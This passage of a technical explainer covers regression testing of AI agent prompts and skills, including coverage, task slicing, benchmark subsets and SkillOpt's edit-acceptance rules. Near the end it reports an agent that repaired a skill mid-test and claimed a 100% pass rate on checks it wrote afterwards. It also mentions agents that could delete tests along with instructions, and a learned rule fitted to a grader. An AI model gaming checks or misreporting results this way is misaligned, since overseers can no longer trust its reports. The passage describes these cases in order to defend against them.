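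Before the first run of the new version, there are no trajectories to label, so the developer has to read each case to match it to conditions. Si and colleagues make this easier by recording three things for every case: the request, the state of the user's cloud resources at the start, and the answers the user will give to the agent's questions. In one of their examples, a skill lets the user reuse an existing private network or create a new one. If a case starts with a suitable network and the user chooses to reuse it, the case covers reuse but not creation.

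This works for conditions that depend on the user or the files. Other conditions arise only from the agent's own choices, such as which tool it uses, and the developer can check those only in trajectories from both versions.

An edit can also affect instructions near the ones it changes. *Synapse* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides a skill into steps and conditions, then selects tests for the edited instruction and closely related ones. In one skill, for answering questions about scanned documents, an instruction to leave out units led the agent to give a company's turnover as "41,809.82" instead of "41,809.82 crores" (a crore is ten million). After an edit told the agent to keep such units, it answered this question correctly but added a comma to an amount written in words on a receipt, so that answer no longer matched the expected one.

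The tool selected the receipt test, which didn't cover the edited instruction, because it covered a neighbouring one about choosing between similar pieces of text. In two recorded runs, the tool added tests covering neighbouring instructions for 23 of 37 proposed edits. A single comma is weak evidence of a side effect, since a model's answers can vary without any edit, but rerunning these tests usually costs little.

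A related instruction in the spreadsheet skill might require workbooks to contain no formula errors. An agent that starts pasting in fixed numbers will write fewer formulas and so make fewer formula errors, which could improve the result for this instruction.

### What full coverage would still miss

An edit can break an uncovered instruction without changing any test result. If a suite covers 43% of a skill's instructions and an edit changes three of them at random, the suite has about an 8% chance (0.43³) of covering all three. For a particular edit, coverage of the changed instructions matters more than the overall percentage. Under Alibaba Cloud's 80% rule, a team can release a skill with four of its 20 instructions untested, and the next edit might change those four.

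A suite that covers every instruction can still miss a regression, because an edit can affect behaviour it doesn't mention, as the length limit did in Claude Code. *SkillFocus* (2026) describes an edit to a spreadsheet skill that changed results more on other tasks than on those it was meant to improve. A developer should therefore keep some cases in the suite that are unrelated to the changed lines.

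The agent can also follow the skill perfectly and still fail the user. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has ten tasks for each of 98 programming skills, with each task aimed at a different part of the skill. One skill, about asynchronous Python code, lowered the share of checks passed by an average of 17.0 points. In some runs, the agent followed the skill's templates instead of the task's explicit instructions and put files in the wrong place. Such a run could satisfy every constraint in the skill, because the instruction the agent violated was in the user's request.

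A regression can turn a pass into "not covered" instead of a fail. Suppose an edit leads the agent to guess a PDF's author instead of reading the metadata. The constraint on how to read metadata no longer applies, so its label changes from pass to "not covered". When comparing versions, the developer should look at every label that changed, including changes to "not covered".

One case per condition is also a small sample. If an edit makes the agent violate an instruction in a tenth of the situations where it applies, a single case run once will miss the problem nine times out of ten.

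Judging errors can look like changes in the agent's behavior. With 20 constraints and ten cases, the judge assigns 200 labels to each version. At the 81.89% agreement measured on SkillsBench, about 36 labels would be wrong, and some of the errors would differ between versions even if the agent behaved identically. For a three-line edit, a person can instead read the relevant parts of the trajectories, and a script can test whether a cell contains a formula.

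Coverage shows only that a case reached the situation an instruction addresses. It doesn't show that the agent would behave differently without the instruction, or that a check would detect the difference. *Mutation testing* examines all three by deliberately adding faults to a copy of the prompt or skill. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) has a model write plausible faulty versions of a prompt and uses a separate probe to confirm that each fault takes effect. The *mutation score* is the share of these versions that make at least one test fail.

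Deleting one instruction is the simplest mutation, and one of those that *AgentAssay* proposes. One example is deleting a skill's warnings to find attacks that are too easy. For the spreadsheet skill, the developer could delete the formula line and run the growth-rate case several times to see whether the agent stops using formulas.

### Coverage of prompts that ask for code

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether a program's tests cover the requirements in the prompt a model used to write it. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, rounds the result and converts it to binary, but returns −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. If the model forgets the −1 case, tests with (*n*, *m*) set to (1, 5) and (7, 13) still run every line of the program, so code coverage is 100%. Only a test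 with *n* greater than *m*, such as (7, 5), exposes the omission.

Their method uses the model's *attention* instead of running the program. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each part of the text influences the processing of the rest. The method splits the prompt into requirements and prompts a model to judge whether a given test follows from them. It then increases the attention on one requirement and repeats the prompt. If the model's confidence in the test rises, the test probably concerns that requirement.

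The measure of confidence is the model's *surprise*, −log *P*, where *P* is the probability it gives to answering yes. A test covers a requirement if:

surprise with extra attention − original surprise < *τ*

The threshold *τ* is zero or slightly below, to ignore small random changes. Suppose the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.75 when the model attends more to the requirement about returning −1. The surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.29, a change of −0.22. With a threshold of −0.1, the test covers the requirement.

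Tambon and colleagues used the method to guide another model in writing extra tests for 156 programs with faults that the existing tests had missed. When they marked the uncovered requirements in the prompt, the new tests detected 48.9% of the faults on one benchmark and 57.4% on the other. When they instead showed the model the faulty program with its uncovered lines marked, the new tests detected 18.2% and 23.5%. They didn't test the prompt without the marks, so some of the advantage may come from working from the requirements instead of from faulty code.

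They also didn't try the method on agents or skills. It needs access to a model's attention, which providers of closed models don't offer, but a developer could use an open model just to compare the texts of cases and instructions. The comparison might help the developer choose which cases to run after an edit. It couldn't replace labels based on trajectories, because an agent may never reach the situation that a case was written to test.

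## Two prompt edits to mini-swe-agent, compared on groups of tasks

Even when a suite covers every changed instruction, a developer who looks only at the overall pass rate can miss a regression, because gains on some cases can cancel losses on others. But a new failure on a single case may be due to chance. Ma, Yang and Kästner therefore recommended judging groups of similar cases, called *slices*. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) propose an automatic way to form slices and find those where a change has made performance worse. They tested it on two model changes and two real prompt edits.

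### The two edits

Both edits come from the revision history of mini-swe-agent, an open-source coding agent. The benchmark's site, SWE-bench (2025), described the agent's main class as having fewer than 100 lines of code and the command line as the agent's only tool. Because the program is so small, much of the model's direction comes from the prompt.

Muse and colleagues ran the old and new versions on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, using Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model. An issue counts as solved if the agent's code passes all the tests for that issue.

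The first edit rewrote the instructions for submitting a solution and renamed the submission command. The old prompt told the agent to submit after finishing its code changes. The new prompt told it to submit after finishing all its work, including reading and testing, and said that the agent could do nothing more after submitting.

The second edit changed how the agent gives commands. Under the old prompt, the model wrote each command in a specially marked block, and the program rejected any response that didn't contain exactly one block. The new prompt asked for at least one tool call instead. The same revision also changed how the program displays the output of commands, so the prompt's wording may not be the only cause of the result.

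| | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, old version | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| Tasks solved, new version | 50.6% | 62.4% |
| Slices | 52 | 60 |
| Slices that got worse | 28 | 12 |
| Median tasks per slice | 6 | 5 |

The second edit led to 123 more solved tasks, but a fifth of the slices got worse. A developer who saw only the overall gain would have had no reason to look for losses. Part of that gain may be recovery from an unusually poor starting point, because the same model had solved 56.4% of the tasks with the earlier agent release used for the first edit.

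### How the slices are formed

The method starts from the old version's trajectories and results. It reduces each trajectory to ten numbers that describe how the agent worked, including the share of steps spent on testing, how concentrated the agent's edits were in a single file, and how many of the files in the official fix the agent also changed.

A search program then looks for a good way to divide the 500 tasks. It begins with random divisions, combines the better ones and makes small random changes, over thousands of rounds. A good division has three properties:

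- The tasks in a slice have the same result under the old version, either nearly all passing or nearly all failing.
- Their trajectories are similar.
- The slices differ clearly from one another.

Each slice must have at least five tasks. Because these aims conflict, the program selects a compromise where improving one aim further would make another much worse.

The slices are very uniform. On average, 97% of the tasks in a slice had the same result for the first edit and 98% for the second, compared with 78 to 84% for two ordinary clustering methods. Muse and colleagues want uniform slices so that a few cases can stand for the rest. But tasks that all passed under the old prompt may react differently to a new one.

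These slices are also harder to interpret than the types of message used to sample the furniture shop's logs. If replies about damaged goods get worse, the developer knows which customers are affected and where to look in the prompt. But the tasks on which the agent spent many steps testing may have no subject in common. For other kinds of agent, the developer would also have to replace some of the ten numbers. A support conversation, for example, has no official fix to compare with.

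### Choosing cases and ranking slices

To save money, the developer runs the new version on only one to four cases from each slice. Muse and colleagues tried two ways of choosing them. The first picks the most central cases, those whose ten numbers are closest to the slice's average. The second starts with the most central case, then repeatedly adds the case farthest from those already chosen. Central cases represent typical behaviour, but including distant ones gives a better chance of catching a problem that affects only part of the slice.

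A classifier then predicts whether each slice got worse, got better or stayed the same. Its inputs are the change in failures among the chosen cases and the share of the slice they make up, and it is trained on the other three changes in the study. The ranking puts slices predicted to have got worse first, followed by those predicted to have got better. Within each group, slices are ordered by how much the agent's way of working changed in ways associated with success or failure, with the largest changes first. The developer can then run the remaining cases in the top slices.

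The study scored each ranking by how early it lists the slices that got worse. The score is the area under a curve that plots the share of these slices found against the share of all slices examined.

| Cases run per slice | First edit | Gain over random order | Second edit | Gain over random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 34% | 0.54 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 47% | 0.54 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 49% | 0.56 | 32% |
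| 4 | 0.58 | 43% | 0.61 | 44% |

*Ranking scores; random order scored 0.40 for the first edit and 0.43 for the second*

For each edit, these scores come from one set-up that the researchers picked from 12 for its good results. The choice mattered little, since even the worst set-up beat random order by at least 20% for both edits.

Random order is a weak baseline, though, because it uses no runs of the new version. Running four cases from each of 52 slices takes 208 runs, or 42% of the benchmark, and the second edit takes 48%. A fairer baseline would use the same runs and put the slices with the most new failures first. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the classifier and the trajectories add.

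The chosen cases also help determine the right answer. Suppose all five tasks in a slice passed under the old prompt and two fail under the new one. Any four of the tasks include at least one failure, which is enough to prove that the slice got worse, since no other task in it can improve to offset the failure. Scoring the ranking only on cases that had not been run would show whether it can predict anything.

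The test also used equal numbers of slices that got worse and slices that did not, 24 of each for the first edit and 12 of each for the second. In the second edit's full set, only one slice in five got worse, so a developer would see more false alarms near the top of the list than in the test.

### How many slices get worse by chance

Muse and colleagues count a slice as worse after any rise in its failure rate, so one new failure is enough in a slice of five tasks. Many slices also consist entirely of tasks that the old version passed, so they can only stay level or get worse. If some of those passes were lucky, rerunning the same prompt would produce failures, and the slice would appear to regress.

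The study repeated the slicing and balancing 30 times, but it doesn't discuss this effect or report a second run of the old prompt to measure it. The criticism is therefore an inference from how the slices are made. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to limit randomness, but agents' results still vary at that setting.

The variation can be large for this kind of model. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral 2, a larger model from the same series, on the same benchmark. With one agent program, it solved 63.5% of the tasks in an average attempt but only 49.1% in all five attempts. Of the tasks it solved in one attempt, it would therefore fail about 23% at least once in the next four.

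*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, contains an accidental control experiment. Two of its set-ups were identical up to the end of the first attempt and used temperature 0. Even so, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed under one set-up and failed under the other. The first-attempt pass rate differed in 27 of 50 projects, and in one project it was 30% under one set-up and zero under the other.

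A simplified example shows what this rate would do to uniform slices. Suppose an old prompt passes every task in 28 slices of ten and fails every task in another 22. If 11.5% of the 500 tasks change result on a second run, about 58 change, and about half of these, 29, go from pass to fail. All 29 come from the 280 tasks that passed, so each of those has about a 10% chance of failing. The chance that a slice of ten has at least one new failure is:

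1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

About 18 of the 50 slices would then get worse without any edit to the prompt, and the overall pass rate would stay at about 56%.

The same calculation with the study's own numbers of tasks and slices gives the number of slices that would get worse in an ordinary rerun as about 19 of 52 for the first edit and about 17 of 60 for the second. The actual numbers were 28 and 12. These estimates are rough because they assume slices of equal size and the 11.5% rate comes from a different model and benchmark. But a rate of 6.5% would be enough to produce 12 worse slices out of 60. The second edit's 12 slices may therefore contain real losses, but the published results can't distinguish those from the changes an ordinary rerun would produce.

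Chance is unlikely to explain the first edit's drop of 5.8 points on 500 paired tasks, even if 20% of the tasks changed result (p ≈ 0.004). It is harder to tell from the slices where the damage was. If passing and failing slices were about equally large, only about 29 of the 52 consisted of tasks that the old prompt had solved, so nearly every slice that could get much worse did. The edit may have hurt performance generally, or it may have caused a few real regressions amid a lot of noise.

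To separate the two, a developer can run the old prompt twice, using the first run to form the slices and the second as the baseline for the new prompt. Lucky passes in the first run then no longer count against the new version. Labelling the slices by comparing the two old runs also shows how many get worse when nothing has changed.

Small slices also need repeated runs. A slice of five tasks is too small for McNemar's test with one run per version, and at least half the slices for the second edit had five tasks or fewer. If a five-task slice looks worse, the developer can run each task five times under each version, for 50 runs in total.

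### Choosing a subset under a budget

Running a benchmark of 500 tasks after every edit is expensive, and many developers run only part of it. For example, OpenHands, another coding agent, has an option to run only a fixed random sample of 50 or 200 tasks. The best way to choose the subset depends on what the developer wants to learn.

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 ways of choosing tasks on ten agent benchmarks, using published results instead of new agent runs. The best method for estimating the overall pass rate sorts tasks into categories by features such as source project, length and whether the text contains an error trace, then takes one task from each category in turn. For one agent based on GPT-5.2 Codex, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified gave a pass rate within 0.8 points of the full result and cost $47 instead of $225. With a fifth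 of the tasks from a programming-contest benchmark, though, the method's typical error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random samples.

A different method was best for finding failures. It used a model to rate each task's difficulty in advance, then selected the hardest tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, 53% of these tasks revealed a failure, compared with 27% of randomly chosen ones. But the estimate of the overall pass rate from this subset was off by about 26 points.

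Neither aim quite suits a regression test, which benefits most from cases that the old version usually passes and that a bad edit could plausibly break. Finding those cases takes a record of earlier runs. The hardest tasks are poor at showing losses because the old version already fails many of them.

Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, use such a record. They group tasks by how many earlier runs passed them, and take the same share of each group. With three earlier runs, for example, there are four groups, from tasks that never passed to tasks that always did. Within each group, they choose the tasks whose trajectories are closest to the group's average. They tested the method on sets of 250 tasks by choosing a subset from earlier runs and using it to estimate the pass rate of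 later ones:

| How the 10% was chosen | Typical error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.3 points | 13.8 points |
| At random within groups by past results | 5.0 points | 9.6 points |
| Nearest the centre of each group | 4.3 points | 8.6 points |

*Errors in the estimated pass rate when the agent's model or settings changed; for the random methods, the largest error is that of a typical draw*

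Most of the improvement comes from grouping tasks by past results, which requires only a list of passes and failures. Analysing the trajectories adds less on average but protects against unlucky draws, where random choice within the groups gave errors of up to 15.9 points. With 30% of the tasks instead of 10%, random choice within the groups was nearly as accurate on average as the trajectory-based method.

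Counting passes over several runs also helps with lucky passes, because it separates tasks that always pass from those that pass sometimes. *CASPER* bases its slices on a single run, so they can't separate the two.

An error of 8.6 points is larger than the drop caused by the first edit to mini-swe-agent. If a developer compared the new prompt's pass rate on the subset with the old prompt's on the full benchmark, the error could hide a drop of that size or make it look like a gain. Running both versions on the same subset avoids much of this error.

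Sampling noise remains, however. If 20% of tasks change result, detecting a 5.8-point drop with 80% power takes about 460 paired tasks. A subset of 50 would detect it only about 15% of the time. Ayyad and colleagues suggest running the full suite before each weekly release and the subset for edits in between. On these figures, the subset can reveal a disastrous edit early, but developers need the weekly run to detect moderate drops. If that run shows a drop, they have to work out which of the week's edits caused it.

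### What a borrowed benchmark can miss

A public benchmark saves a developer much of the work of building a suite. SWE-bench Verified comes with 500 tasks, the code for each from before the fix, and tests that check the result automatically. But its tasks are all of one kind, in which the agent receives a written issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to change the code.

Users also ask coding agents to explain code, review someone else's change or plan a new feature. The benchmark includes none of these requests, though the first edit to mini-swe-agent could affect any of them because it changed when the agent should consider its work finished. The second edit let the agent issue several commands at once. If that made the agent more careless, for example by deleting files before looking at them, the benchmark score would drop only if the final code failed its tests.

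Devstral Small 2 may also have been trained on the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives models' exposure to the tasks during training as one of two reasons OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one Django issue from a short hint. OpenAI didn't test Devstral Small 2, so how much of the benchmark that model has memorized is unknown.

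Memorized fixes distort a comparison of two prompts less than a comparison of two models, because the same model has memorized the same fixes under both prompts. They can still hide a regression. Suppose an edit leads the agent to change code before it has read the surrounding files. The agent would often make mistakes on an unfamiliar project, but it may still pass a task whose fix it has memorized, in which case the edit will look harmless.

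The second reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had serious problems in their tests or descriptions. An agent can pass one of the tasks only by creating a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions. Under most prompts, an agent will fail such a task even with a correct solution, so running it costs money without helping to compare the prompts. If the agent happens to guess the name under one version of the prompt and not the other, the task adds noise to the comparison.

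A developer can reduce both problems by adding tasks from the project the agent will work on. Changes that colleagues made after the model's training ended are particularly useful, because the model can't have seen them. Each task can start from the code before the change, and the project's own tests can check the result once someone has made sure that they don't reject other correct solutions. A few dozen such tasks are too few to measure a small drop in the pass rate, but they can cover kinds of work that the benchmark leaves out.

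## SkillOpt: when one suite approves many edits

The two edits to mini-swe-agent were each tested on the benchmark once. When a program such as Microsoft's SkillOpt proposes the edits, one suite may test dozens of them, and some will pass by luck.

### How SkillOpt accepts an edit

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divides the available tasks into three sets. It uses training tasks to find what goes wrong under the current skill, validation tasks to choose which edits to keep, and test tasks to measure the final skill. The default split is 20%, 10% and 70%.

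The agent first runs a batch of training tasks, normally 40. A second model, the optimizer, reads the trajectories and proposes small additions, deletions and replacements. SkillOpt applies the most promising edits, by default at most four, and runs the new version on the validation tasks. It keeps that version only if its mean score is strictly higher than the current version's. After a rejection, SkillOpt tells the optimizer which edits failed and how far the score fell. By default, SkillOpt goes through the training tasks four times and then exports the version with the best validation score.

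After the second and each later pass, SkillOpt also compares the latest skill with the previous pass's skill on 20 training tasks. The optimizer writes advice into the skill based on which tasks got worse, but a regression on these tasks doesn't block an edit.

### What the experiments measured

Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt on six benchmarks with seven models, and ran some of the tests inside Codex and Claude Code. It was best or tied for best in all 52 combinations they measured. With GPT-5.5 outside those two programs, the average score rose from 58.8 without a skill to 82.3. They tried different SkillOpt settings on three of the benchmarks:

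| Benchmark | No skill | Human-written skill | SkillOpt, default settings | SkillOpt, main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions) | 77.7 | 81.8 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 41.8 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.6 | 38.4 | 61.3 | 66.9 |

*Test scores with GPT-5.5*

All these scores come from the test tasks, which weren't used to accept edits. But Yang and colleagues used test scores to compare more than 20 settings, and each main result in the table equals the highest score in that comparison on the standard split. They may therefore have chosen the settings based on test scores, though they don't say so. This could explain only a small part of the gains, since the default settings also did much better than no skill.

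No SkillOpt experiment removed the validation step. Removing the memory of rejected edits lowered the three default scores by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Removing both the advice written after each pass and the optimizer's notes lowered the SpreadsheetBench score from 77.5 to 55.0. Microsoft's blog post *SkillOpt* reports that the validation step rejected most proposed edits and left one to four accepted edits in each of six final skills. This shows that the step is strict, but not that the rejected edits were harmful. In *MultiEvoSkill* (2026), a different system with five acceptance checks, removing any one check lowered scores by 1.46 to 14.74 points.

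A separate test set can't reveal a fault in the grader. For SpreadsheetBench, SkillOpt learned a rule that the agent should write calculated values into cells instead of relying on Excel to recalculate formulas, because the grader reads the values. The same grader scores the test tasks, so the rule probably helps there too, even though someone who updates a workbook every month would still want formulas.

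### Why repeated use wears a suite out

Suppose an optimizer proposes ten edits that have no real effect, and tries each on 20 cases that pass independently 70% of the time. An average version passes 14 cases, but the best of the ten passes about 17. It looks 15 points better than it is. A quicker estimate multiplies the standard error of one score by 1.54, the average maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution:

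√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) × 1.54 ≈ 16 points

Independent cases that each pass 70% of the time are a noisy example. If 14 cases always passed and 6 always failed, rerunning them would never raise the score by chance.

An edit that scores well by luck also makes later edits harder to accept. SkillOpt stores the score of each accepted version and doesn't measure it again. If a version passes 17 cases by luck, the next one needs 18. An edit that truly raises the pass rate from 70% to 80% would then be accepted 21% of the time, compared with 80% if the stored score were 14.

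Running each case several times reduces this kind of luck, but an edit can also reliably help on the 20 cases in the suite and have no effect, or do harm, on other requests. Because each decision favours edits that suit these cases, after many decisions the skill may fit the suite better than it fits other requests, which is called *overfitting*. A developer who rewrites a prompt ten times by hand and keeps the best version runs the same risk.

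Hu and Tang (2026) measured the combined effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, proposing four versions each time, and checked the final version on 600 other questions. The score in the loop was 13 to 20 points too high when it reused 16 cases, and 1 to 5 points too high when it reused 256.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, ran SkillOpt and two other optimizers on longer agent tasks, with at most 30 validation tasks. On average, the 16 resulting skills solved only 0.1 percentage points more test tasks than the hand-written skill they started from. For the ten skills from SkillOpt and one of the other optimizers, GEPA, the researchers also counted the tasks that changed result:

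| | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Validation tasks | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| Test tasks | 8.9% | 6.9% |

The suite used to approve the edits showed few losses, but the test tasks showed more than twice as many. Some of the test losses may be noise, because two runs of the starting skill differed on 1.9 to 7.8% of tasks in each direction.

The large gains that Yang and colleagues report may depend partly on a weak starting point. When Zhou and colleagues started SkillOpt and GEPA from a three-word skill, test success on business workflows rose by 18 and 19 points with one model, but only to the level those optimizers had reached from the hand-written skill.

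Validation gains sometimes carry over to the test set. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran SkillOpt with Qwen3.8-27B. On maths problems, the validation score rose by 6 points and the test score by 3.6. On a question-answering benchmark, however, SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits, which raised the validation score by 15.6 points but lowered the test score by 3.2.

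### Keeping some cases for the end

For skill descriptions, the Agent Skills guide recommends a small version of the same three-way split. The developer shuffles the trigger requests, then uses about 60% to find failures and guide changes and the other 40% to choose between versions. Both parts need the same mix of requests that should and should not trigger the skill, and the split stays fixed. The guide warns against copying keywords from failed requests into the description and suggests addressing the general kind of request they represent.

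About five rounds are usually enough. The best version may not be the last. The developer then tries the chosen description on 5 to 10 fresh requests.

With 20 requests, only 8 are used to choose between versions. If five descriptions are equally good and each passes any given request 80% of the time, the best of the five will pass 7.6 of the 8 on average, or 95%. The fresh requests give a fairer but imprecise estimate. If 8 of 10 pass, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Once the developer uses failures on the fresh requests to revise the description, those requests are no longer fresh.

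As a larger final check, Hu and Tang ran the first and last instructions on 64 cases not used to choose versions. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A team that edits a skill every week could keep such a set and run it only before major releases.

### When a higher average hides broken cases

Suppose the old skill passes 14 of 20 validation cases. An edit fixes four of the six failures but breaks three of the passing cases. The new skill passes 15, so SkillOpt accepts it, even though it fails 21% of the cases the old one passed. The next comparison starts from the new version, and no later check requires those three cases to pass again.

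Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured such losses in SkillOpt with four models on five benchmarks. The accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the skill had already solved. Run-to-run variation could easily explain the smallest figures, but the largest are much harder to explain that way, since reruns of the starting skill in Zhou and colleagues' experiments lost at most 7.8% of all tasks.

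SAGE replaces the comparison of averages with three conditions. The edit must fix more cases than it breaks, with an option to count each broken case more heavily. The gains must be significant in a one-sided paired test. The edit must break no more than a set share of the cases that used to pass. When fixed and broken cases count equally, eight fixed and none broken is significant at the 5% level, but five fixed and three broken is not.

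### What stricter rules cost

Stricter rules also reject good edits. The following calculations use made-up suites to show how often.

A developer can name *protected cases* that must never fail, such as a request to delete a customer's account without permission. Suppose there are 20, and the agent passes each one 98% of the time with or without the edit. The agent will then fail at least one of them 33% of the time, even though the edit is harmless. If the developer rejects an edit only when the same case fails twice in a row, a harmless edit is rejected less than 1% of the time. But if an edit makes the agent fail one case half the time, this rule catches the failure on that case only 25% of the time instead of 50%. Cases that the agent sometimes fails before the edit are therefore poor choices for protected cases.

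Limiting the net loss in each group of similar cases, or slice, catches losses that gains elsewhere would hide. Suppose a suite has five slices of 20 cases, and 10% of cases change result between two runs of the same skill, as often from pass to fail as from fail to pass. If no slice may have a net loss of more than one case, the rule rejects 51% of edits that have no effect, and some good edits too. Allowing a net loss of three lowers this to about 4%, but then a slice's pass rate can fall by 15 percentage points without blocking the edit.

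The developer can also require a gain larger than ordinary variation. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), the program has a self-editing agent treat any difference within two standard errors as noise. On the 20 cases with a 70% pass rate, that margin is about 29 points. An edit that truly raises the pass rate to 80% would exceed it only about 10% of the time. With 200 cases, the margin is 9 points, and the same edit would exceed it about 57% of the time.

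A rule that takes less compute is to accept an edit only if it scores higher in two runs. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, keeping any version that scored higher in one run accepted an unchanged skill 24 to 41% of the time. Requiring a higher score in a second run as well reduced this to 6 to 17%, but kept only 55 to 94% of the edits that truly solved two more validation tasks, depending on the setting.

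Rejecting several edits together can also discard good ones. In an experiment in *EVISKILL* (2026), a model picked up to three promising edits from revisions that had failed validation. Applying only those edits to the previous skill measurably helped, though the test used the full training set.

Evidence is mixed on whether strict rules lead to better skills. SAGE produced higher final scores than SkillOpt's own rule in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. Hu and Tang found no overall benefit from the rules they tried. On a question-classification task, requiring a significant result on a paired test with 16 cases reduced the real gain by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another.

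*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested two acceptance rules on a set of edits in which one was helpful and most were unhelpful. The simple rule, which kept every edit that scored higher, led to 30 to 42% mistaken acceptances, while a stricter test accepted only the helpful edit. When the available improvement was smaller, about 18 points, the stricter test gained 14 points and the simple rule gained all 18.

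These results suggest that strict rules are most useful when edits often break things that already work. They do the most harm when the suite is too small to confirm real improvements. For a skill that many people rely on, a developer may reasonably accept slower improvement to avoid regressions. It also makes sense to use different rules for different cases, such as protecting a few serious ones and using a simple average for the rest.

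### Who should hold the cases

An agent that writes both the edit and its tests can omit tests for whatever the edit breaks, even unintentionally, if it overlooks the same situation both times. It can also fit the tests to its own output. *AEVAL* (Anand, Wang et al., 2026) describes an incident at NVIDIA in which a skill failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent running the test repaired the skill, ran it again and reported a 100% pass rate on checks it had written after seeing the corrected output.

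Anand and colleagues' remedy is to write the checks before the run and have a separate agent, which can't change the skill or its output, do the grading. If the task succeeded only because the first agent repaired the skill, the affected checks count as failures. They illustrate this with individual cases but don't measure how often it prevents a wrong verdict.

A separate grader doesn't fully protect against a bad edit, though. AEVAL bases its checks on the skill's instructions and the expected outcome, and the test case file is in the skill's folder. If an agent can edit that folder, it could delete an instruction and the case that tests it in one change. It is safer to take the cases and checks from the old version's folder and keep the agent from editing them.

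SkillOpt's optimizer edits only the skill and reads trajectories only from training tasks, while the validation tasks and their grader stay fixed. Its input still includes how far rejected edits lowered the validation score, so separating training from validation tasks slows overfitting but doesn't prevent it.

The agent also shouldn't choose the number of cases. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* reports that an agent allowed to choose tests on a handful of tasks and mistakes chance for a real effect.

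Some cases can be generated automatically. In *Small but Mighty* (2026), a paper on agents that rewrite their own code, automatically generated tests rejected 59.9% of the rewrites that changed the code's behaviour, while the projects' existing tests rejected 25.3%. An agent can therefore help by proposing new cases, as long as it can't remove or weaken old ones.
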